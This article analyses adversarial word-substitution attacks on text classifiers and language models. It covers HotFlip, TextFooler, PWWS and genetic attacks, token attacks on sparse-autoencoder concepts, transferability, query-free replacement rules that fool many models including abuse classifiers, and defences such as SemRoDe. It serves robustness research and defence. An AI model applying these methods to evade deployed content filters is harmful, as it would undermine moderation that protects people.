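Their version of HotFlip picks positions at random and uses the gradient only to choose replacements. At each position, it lists the 50 tokens with the highest estimated increase in loss, runs the model with each, and keeps the one that raises the loss most, if any does. For each edit, the control puts a random token from the vocabulary in the same position. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each successive token. For the smallest GPT-2, it was 3.92 before any edits.

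| Model | Gradient, up to 5% changed | Random, same positions | Gradient, up to 30% changed | Random, same positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

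The chosen tokens did more harm than random ones in every model at both rates. They also changed the models' continuations more. In the smallest GPT-2 at the 30% rate, the edit distance between the continuations before and after the attack, as a share of their length, was 0.64 for chosen tokens and 0.57 for random ones. The chosen tokens also disturbed that model's internal vectors more.

Even so, random tokens produce much of the effect. In the smallest GPT-2, they raised the loss 61% as much as the chosen tokens did at the lower rate and 65% as much at the higher one. An attack's success at a position is therefore weak evidence that it found an unusually effective token for that position.

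The remaining gap isn't entirely due to the gradient either. Each chosen token is the best of 50 that the attack tried on the model, while each random token is a single untested draw. Testing 50 random tokens and keeping the worst would be a fairer control, and the study doesn't include one. Its own test of the list's length suggests that this matters. At the 30% rate, the loss in GPT-2 was 8.91 when the attack considered only the token with the highest estimate, and 11.65 when it considered the top 100. The first figure is barely above the 8.52 for random tokens. (The two aren't strictly comparable, because an attack with one candidate probably makes fewer edits.)

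A longer list helps because the token with the highest estimate isn't always the most harmful. One possible reason is curvature. Another is that the model has to predict the new token as well as read it, so an unlikely token raises the loss directly. The gradient with respect to the input vector doesn't include that effect.

Chan and colleagues point out that they used only one source of text and two families of models. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards. The attack was not required to preserve meaning, so the gap may be a different size for substitutions that a reader would accept.

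### One token and the concepts inside a model

Loss and labels show how much harm an edit does, but not whether two edits disturb the model in the same way. One way to check is with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses a model's internal vector as a combination of a few active units from a very large set. Ideally, each unit stands for a concept that people can name.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether changing one token can change which concepts are active. They attacked two Gemma 2 models and a Llama 3 model. For each position in a text, the attack uses gradients to list 300 promising tokens, tries a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. They measured the result by concept overlap, the share of the k most active concepts that two texts have in common.

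In the larger Gemma model, replacing or adding one token typically reduced the overlap between a text and its altered version from 100% to between 20% and 30%. In the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", replacing "Depot" with "UITableView", a name from computer code, reduced the overlap to 23.8%. The attack could also increase a text's overlap with an unrelated one. Changing "sales" to "defenses" in "Federated sales decline in August" raised its overlap with a headline about a runner from 27.1% to 61.3%.

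These averages cover every position in a text, plus one token added at the end. So the attack didn't depend on finding the right word to change, unlike attacks on classifiers, where position often matters a lot.

As a control, Li and colleagues had another language model replace one word with a synonym, 50 times per text. The average overlap in active concepts with the original text was 66% to 73%, depending on the model and autoencoder. An ordinary synonym therefore displaces about 30% of the active concepts, compared with 70% to 80% for the attack. But no synonym swap switched any of the researchers' selected concepts on or off, while the attack could switch off about 90% of them in the larger Gemma model.

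The difference between the attack and the synonyms has several causes. The attack can test as many as 2,000 altered texts per position and keeps the best, whereas the control is an average of 50 untested swaps. The attack's tokens can also be unrelated to the words they replace, which slightly changes the text's meaning. Substituting a random token at the same position, as in Chan and colleagues' experiment, would show how much of the change comes from replacing the word with something irrelevant.

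Li and colleagues argue that the underlying model barely changed. They trained simple classifiers on its internal vectors to recognise a broad property of each text, such as whether a headline is about business. After the attacks, the share of texts with that property that the classifiers missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the broad topic survived, but "Office UITableView" can still look like business news without the company's name, so the different concepts in the autoencoder's output may have been accurate.

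The same measurements could help compare two attacks that put different tokens in the same place. One could calculate the Jaccard index between the sets of concepts that the two edits remove. However, if each edit removed a random 75% of the active concepts, the expected index would be about 0.6 by chance, so even a large overlap would be weak evidence that the two tokens had affected the model in the same way.

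## Testing what agreement says about embeddings

Two attacks may make the same edit because they share a candidate list, because the victim model is sensitive to that edit, or for both reasons. One can tell these causes apart by changing the attack and the victim model separately and seeing which change alters the edits.

### Changing one side at a time

Researchers can test the effect of the attack's candidate source by switching it, for example from WordNet to counter-fitted vectors, while keeping the victim model, search method, constraints and budget the same. They can test the effect of the victim's embeddings by running the same attack on two models that differ only in their embeddings.

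| What changes | If the edits stay the same | If the edits change |
|---|---|---|
| The attack's candidate source | The victim's responses or the search method determine them | Any earlier agreement came largely from shared candidates |
| The victim's embeddings | The candidate list, the search method or the victims' shared training data determine them | The victim's embeddings affect the choice |

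Comparing the positions that attacks change can lead to a different conclusion than comparing the replacements they choose. In the "dullest" example, the victim model seems to have determined the position, and the candidate sources seem to have determined the replacement.

Training the same victim twice from different random starting values also changes the edits a little, so the other differences should be measured against that one. Suppose that replacement agreement is 0.60 between two trainings of one victim, 0.55 between victims with different embeddings and 0.10 between two candidate sources. Changing the embeddings then lowers agreement by 0.05, and changing the source lowers it by 0.50. All four combinations of source and victim are worth running, because the victim's embeddings may matter only when the candidate list leaves enough choice.

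An attack that uses only the victim's output can't measure distances between the victim's vectors. In many victims, the layer after the embedding table first multiplies each vector by a matrix of weights. Suppose someone multiplies the second number in every vector by ten and divides the matching weights by ten. The victim still gives the same output for every text, so the attack makes the same edits. But in the two-number example from the first section, the similarity between "film" (4, 3) and "Tuesday" (−3, 4) rises from 0 to 0.98.

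HotFlip's estimate doesn't change either, because the gradient shrinks in that direction by as much as the vectors stretch. An attack that snaps to the nearest vector could choose differently. If edits change along with the victim's embeddings, then, the victim treats the words differently, but how far apart their vectors lie is a separate measurement. (BERT normalises its input vectors first, so this rescaling would change its output.)

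### Recognising an attack from its edits

If all attacks on a model made the same edits, nobody could tell from an altered text which attack had produced it. In *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Xie, Brophy and colleagues tested whether a classifier can. They ran twelve attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet models, using three datasets for sentiment and three for abusive comments, and kept about 1.5 million altered texts that fooled the models. They then trained a separate classifier to identify the attack. Its options were eleven attacks (they merged two versions of TextBugger) and "unaltered", so random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

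The table shows how this classifier's accuracy rose as it received more information. The figures are averages over the six datasets for attacks on RoBERTa, using an ensemble of decision trees.

| Information about the text | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| BERT's vector for the text | 30% |
| Also length, capitals, unusual characters and similar features | 52% |
| Also how probable language models find its tokens | 54% |
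| Also a victim model's activations and gradients | 59% |

In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) published the dataset, which contains 1,504,607 altered texts. They fine-tuned BERT on the labelling task before adding the other features, and reached an average accuracy of 66.7%. Accuracy was much higher, at 91.7%, for telling altered texts from unaltered ones.

The mistakes are more informative than the accuracy, because they show which attacks resemble each other. The percentages below are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded averages that Xie and colleagues report. VIPER replaces characters with look-alikes, and FasterGenetic and IGA are variants of the genetic attack.

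| Attack | Correct labels | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER | nearly 100% | none |
| HotFlip | 69% | Genetic (21%) |
| Genetic | 63% | HotFlip (18%) |
| TextFooler | 48% | unaltered text (14%) |
| SememePSO | 36% | IGA (13%) |
| FasterGenetic | 28% | TextFooler (25%) |

FasterGenetic and TextFooler search differently, but both limit the distance between word vectors and both come from the TextAttack library, so they probably draw on the same counter-fitted neighbours. The classifier's confusion between them fits the view that the source of candidate words shapes the edits more than the search does. But the confusion is mostly one-sided, with only about 7% of TextFooler's texts mistaken for FasterGenetic's.

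Genetic and HotFlip are harder to explain, because Genetic evolves populations of texts and HotFlip follows gradients. Both versions came from a different library, OpenAttack, which seems to reformat the text. In one comment that begins "YOu", both printed OpenAttack versions change this to "You" and add a space before the next comma. None of the TextAttack versions adds that space. The classifier may therefore be detecting the software as well as the edits, which would also explain why surface features help so much.

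#### Different texts for different attacks

The classifier may also have learned which texts each attack started from. The printed success rates and counts imply that, on one set of film-review sentences, TextFooler and FasterGenetic each tried about 6,000 texts, while HotFlip and Genetic each tried around 90,000 (counting a text once per victim). On the three abuse datasets, all the attacks tried about the same number of texts, and labelling was harder. For attacks on RoBERTa, Asthana and colleagues report best accuracies of 57% to 64% on the abuse datasets and 66% to 80% on the sentiment datasets. The abuse datasets may also be harder for other reasons.

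The classifier still confused the attacks when each had the same number of texts. On Wikipedia comments, it mislabeled 22% of FasterGenetic's texts as TextFooler's, 29% of Genetic's as HotFlip's, and 29% of HotFlip's as Genetic's.

#### A new victim

Xie and colleagues' test across victims is the most relevant to the two-way design. They trained the classifier on attacks against two victims and tested it on attacks against the third. The tree ensemble's average accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 57.3% when the victim was the same in training and testing. The features that identify an attack therefore hardly depend on which of these models it targeted. But all three models are transformers, and training on two victims instead of one may have offset some of the loss in accuracy.

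Attacks may be recognisable even when they change the same words. Asthana and colleagues print eight attacks' versions of a sentence that ends "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole". Six of the attacks changed "dissatisfied", each differently, producing "satisfied", "displeased", "incensed", "dazzling" and two misspellings. Genetic and TextBugger both replaced "neither" with "nor", the only edit that appears twice.

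"Satisfied" also reverses the meaning. Crowdworkers judged that about half of the attacks in the sentiment datasets kept the original label, compared with about 81% in the abuse datasets. So attacks can agree on a position just because the sentence's meaning depends on the word there.

### Changing the victim's embeddings

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained 63 victim models that differed in architecture, tokenisation, embedding type and number of layers. They attacked each model with PWWS and Genetic, taking candidate substitutions from WordNet for both, and tested the successful edits on the other models.

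Transfer is the share of these altered texts that also fool a second model. The baseline is transfer between two copies of each model, trained from different random starting values. The table shows how far transfer fell below that baseline when the models differed in one respect.

| What differs | News, PWWS | News, Genetic | Film reviews, PWWS | Film reviews, Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 0.286 | 0.030 | 0.285 | 0.049 |
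| Architecture | 0.197 | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.021 |
| Embedding type | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.114 | 0.015 |
| Number of layers | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

Under PWWS on the news articles, changing the embedding type reduces transfer by 8.5 percentage points, less than a third of the loss from changing the tokenisation. The changes rank in the same order in all four columns, but the losses under Genetic are four to eleven times smaller. Genetic may leave little room for a loss, either because its altered texts are so damaging that they fool most models or because they are so specific to one training run that they seldom transfer even to a copy of the model.

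These results do not show that embeddings matter little. "Embedding type" here means the starting vectors for whole words, which were random or came from GloVe, word2vec or fastText. Switching from words to characters also replaces the entire embedding table, so some of the loss attributed to tokenisation may come from embeddings. If training adjusted the starting vectors, learning from the same labelled texts would have made the models more alike.

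The effect also depends on the direction of transfer. On the news articles, 50.3% of the texts that fooled one GloVe model also fooled another, but only 38.9% of the texts that fooled randomly initialised models also fooled GloVe models. Texts that fooled GloVe models transferred to randomly initialised ones with almost no loss, fooling them 48.1% of the time. A victim's own vectors therefore matter when it is a GloVe model, but much less when it started from random vectors. Texts that fooled word-based models fooled character-based ones only about 22% of the time.

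Transfer also differs from agreement, because an edit found on one model can work on another even if an attack on the second model might have found a different edit that works better. Yuan and colleagues attacked all 63 models with the same candidates, so comparing the edits found on each model would have completed this half of the design.

#### Moving the synonyms together

A stronger intervention comes from Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*. They add a term to the training loss that acts only on the victim's word vectors. For a word w, with d the distance between two vectors, the term is

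(average of d(w, s) over synonyms s) − (average of min(d(w, r), α) over random words r) + α

Training makes this small by pulling synonyms together and pushing other words apart, up to a distance α. For GloVe vectors, α was about 6.0, or 70% of the initial average distance between words. The later layers train as usual.

The table shows the accuracy of a convolutional network on long film reviews.

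| Training | No attack | PWWS | Genetic | SememePSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| With the added term | 88.1% | 81.1% | 81.4% | 81.1% |

So rearranging the victim's vectors removed most of the weakness and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two points. An LSTM gave similar results, with accuracy under PWWS rising from 0.2% to 79.0%. This is good evidence that distances in the victim's embedding space can determine whether a substitution works, at least when the later layers are trained together with the embeddings.

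However, the defence and the attacks used the same synonym set of at most eight close neighbours per word in counter-fitted GloVe. The defence therefore pulled together exactly the words that the attacks could swap. Attacking the same network with substitutes proposed by BERT would show whether the protection extends to other words and fill in one of the missing combinations in the two-way design.

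Yang and colleagues measured accuracy, so the results don't show whether the attacks chose different edits after the change. A later comparison would have few texts to work with, because PWWS fooled the defended network on only about 70 of the 1,000 reviews used.

### Replacement rules that need no victim

When an edit works on models with different embeddings, the cause may be the data on which they all trained. Yuan and colleagues explored this by extracting general rules of the form "in texts with label z, replace w with v". They found them in four steps:

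1. Choose six models whose combined weaknesses cover those of the other models well, and average their outputs.
2. In each training text, try every permitted replacement for every word.
3. Record how far the replacement lowers the score of the correct label, and add the amounts by which it raises the scores of the other labels.
4. Average these totals over all training texts with the same label that contain the word.

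The average is the rule's strength. The attack applies the strongest rules that fit a new text, changing up to 30% of its words without querying the victim model.

In the printed news examples, the rules turn "President Bush" into "Chairman Bush", "Nortel Networks" into "Nortel Web", and "keep tax cuts" into "preserve tax cuts". Each finished text fooled all 63 models.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether such rules merely reflect the dataset by building a second set of rules without any models. These rules use pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word occurs with a label than it would if the two were unrelated. A rule is strong if the original word is associated with the correct label and its replacement is associated with a different one. The table gives average success over the 63 models.

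| Method | Queries to the victim | Success, news | Success, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from word counts | none | 39.6% | 79.0% |
| Rules from six models | none | 69.0% | 87.7% |
| PWWS | 176 and 98 on average | 69.1% | 92.0% |
| Genetic | 381 and 131 on average | 82.4% | 95.8% |

Rules based on word counts are 90% as successful as rules from models on film reviews, and 57% as successful on news. Much of what transfers between models could therefore come from associations between words and labels in the training texts, particularly for film reviews. A test using random synonyms, with the same limit of changing 30% of the words, would show how much of this success depends on those associations.

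Some of the rules for film reviews look like accidents of the dataset. One rule replaces "web" with "network" to make a positive review seem negative, and another replaces "toilet" with "bathroom" to make a negative review seem positive. Nine of the twenty words in the printed rules, including these four, have the same high score for one label and zero for the other, which suggests that they appear in reviews with only one label. If they are also rare, a few reviews could have created the association. But not every rule reflects a bias, since replacing "average" with "mediocre" makes a review more negative for people as well.

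The rules were less effective against the BERT family, with success rates of 33.0% on news and 58.3% on film reviews. PWWS reached 33.2% on news, so the rules did almost as well on that dataset without querying the victim model. In a separate test on sentence pairs, rules chosen using six models succeeded 68% to 74% of the time against three other models, within about two percentage points of TextFooler.

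In the two-way design, attacks could choose the same substitutions against victims with quite different embeddings because the victims share training data. Ruling this out requires a third change, training the victims on different texts for the same task.

### Training on one attack to resist another

*SemRoDe* offers the strongest argument that attacks with different candidates affect a model in the same way. Its defence first uses one attack to alter 10% of the training texts. During training, BERT computes a vector h for each whole text just before classifying it, and the defence tries to make these vectors similar for altered and unaltered texts:

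loss = classification loss + λ ‖(average of φ(h), unaltered texts) − (average of φ(h), altered texts)‖²

Here φ maps the vectors into a larger space in which two groups have the same average only if they have the same distribution, and λ sets the weight of the term. The term, called maximum mean discrepancy, compares the two groups as wholes, without pairing each text with its altered version or using labels.

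The table shows BERT's accuracy on film reviews under four attacks. Each figure comes from 500 texts, so its standard error is about two percentage points or less.

| Training | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| TextFooler's texts added to the data | 21.0% | 31.6% | 11.8% | 4.0% |
| Defence, using PWWS | 37.0% | 45.8% | 38.2% | 28.2% |
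| Defence, using BERT-Attack | 38.2% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 29.4% |
| Defence, using TextFooler | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| Defence, using TextBugger | 37.4% | 47.6% | 39.4% | 28.8% |

Training with any of the four attacks raises accuracy against TextFooler from 13.8% to between 38% and 40%, although the attacks' candidate lists barely overlap. Training on the attack used in the test gives no advantage. The model trained with PWWS is the weakest of the four against PWWS, though the difference could be due to chance. Adding TextFooler's texts to the training data in the usual way doesn't help.

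*SemRoDe* explains this by suggesting that substitutions from all four sources move texts into a shared "adversarial" region of the model's final vectors, and that the defence merges this region with the one for ordinary texts. If so, two attacks could choose completely different words and still shift the final vectors in the same direction.

The other datasets fit this explanation less well. On news articles, defences trained with three of the attacks raised BERT's accuracy against TextFooler from 30.4% to 68% or more, but the defence trained with PWWS reached only 35.0%. It also lowered accuracy against PWWS itself, from 56.2% to 45.0%. On single film-review sentences, accuracy against TextFooler ranged from 32.6% to 49.0% depending on the training attack. On news, simply adding altered texts to the data raised accuracy to 51.6%, so this method's failure on film reviews isn't general. Each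 setting had one training run, so a failed run could explain the PWWS result.

#### Does the defence just make the model less sensitive?

The added term could make the model respond less to any change in a text. One way to check is to test attacks that don't substitute words. The table compares an ordinary BERT with one whose defence was trained on TextFooler.

| Attack | Success, ordinary BERT | Success, defended BERT | Reduction |
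|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.0% | 54.6% | 35% |
| PWWS | 75.4% | 55.9% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | 62.1% | 48.0% | 23% |
| TextBugger | 93.3% | 66.7% | 29% |
| Character insertions | 44.6% | 31.6% | 29% |
| Punctuation insertions | 58.4% | 40.7% | 30% |
| Gradient-based substitutions | 35.8% | 21.4% | 40% |

The defence reduces the success of character and punctuation insertions by about as large a share as it does for word attacks, even though it was never trained on those insertions. *SemRoDe* cites this as support for its view that all such edits move text into a region separate from ordinary text. But the same result would follow if the defence made the model less sensitive to edits in general, even if synonyms from different lists had no common effect.

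The defence's success depends, however, on which term is added. When it used a plain distance between the vectors instead, accuracy against TextFooler was 8.0%, below the ordinary model's 13.8%. With a term that matched only the correlations within the vectors, accuracy was 21.0%.

According to the listed settings, only the defended models also had their first 11 layers fixed during training, which left just the last of BERT's 12 layers and the output layer to learn. Fixing the layers could itself change how easily attacks succeed. One hint of this is that accuracy against TextFooler was already 31.8% when λ, the weight of the added term, was 0.1. That is about 70% of the way to the best result, which came at 0.5. The test with λ at 0 doesn't show whether fixing the layers matters, because its results are identical to those of the ordinary model and probably come from it. A model with fixed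 layers and no added term would separate the two effects.

The fixed layers also limit what we can learn about embeddings from the defence. They probably include the token vectors. If so, training did not change BERT's input embeddings, and the gains must come from how the last layer combines information. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, by contrast, the added term changed the word vectors directly.

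#### Does it recognise the search method?

The four attacks in *SemRoDe* all used the same search, which tries replacing words in order of importance. They therefore probably changed many of the same positions, and the defence could have become robust to changes at those positions, whatever the new words were. The following test used the same defence, trained on TextFooler, but changed the attacker's search. The figures are accuracy after the attack.

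| Attacker's search | Ordinary BERT | Defended BERT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking, as in training | 13.8% | 39.0% | 25.2 |
| Particle swarm | 13.6% | 38.6% | 25.0 |
| Beam search | 15.6% | 28.2% | 12.6 |
| Greedy, without a ranking | 10.2% | 27.4% | 17.2 |

At least half of the gain remains after each change of search, so the defence didn't learn only the ranking. The best evidence that it learned something about the ranking is that beam search is slightly weaker than the ranked search against the ordinary model but much stronger against the defended one. The drop under greedy search is less clear, because greedy search is also the strongest attack on the ordinary model, whose accuracy had little further to fall.

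Particle swarm is the exception, since it uses no ranking and the gain is almost the same as before. A shared search can't explain that result, unless the query limit kept the swarm from finding the edits the other searches found.

#### Measuring the direction directly

All four attacks also stop as soon as the label changes. The texts they produce may therefore lie close together in the model's final layer because they have all just crossed the same decision boundary. This would create a shared "adversarial" region even if the words had nothing else in common.

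A direct test would compare how two attacks move the same text's vector. Let h be the victim's final vector for the original text, and h_A and h_B its vectors after attacks A and B. The cosine similarity between h_A − h and h_B − h measures how closely the two moves align. But some of that similarity is guaranteed. With two labels and a linear output layer, as in *SemRoDe*'s models, the label depends only on how far the vector lies along one direction, so every successful attack on a given text has to move its vector the same way along that direction.

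Suppose the first of three numbers gives a text's position along this direction. One attack moves the text by (3, 1, 0) and another by (3, 0, 1). The two moves have a high cosine similarity, 0.9, only because both attacks changed the label. Without the first number, the moves are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity is 0.

The comparison therefore has to remove that direction first. It also needs two baselines, one from attacks on different texts with the same label and one from random synonym swaps at the same positions. If the remaining similarity is well above both baselines, different words affect the model in a similar way. Repeating the measurement at each layer would show where the similarity begins, because two unrelated replacements may start far apart in the victim model's embedding space and have the same effect only several layers later.
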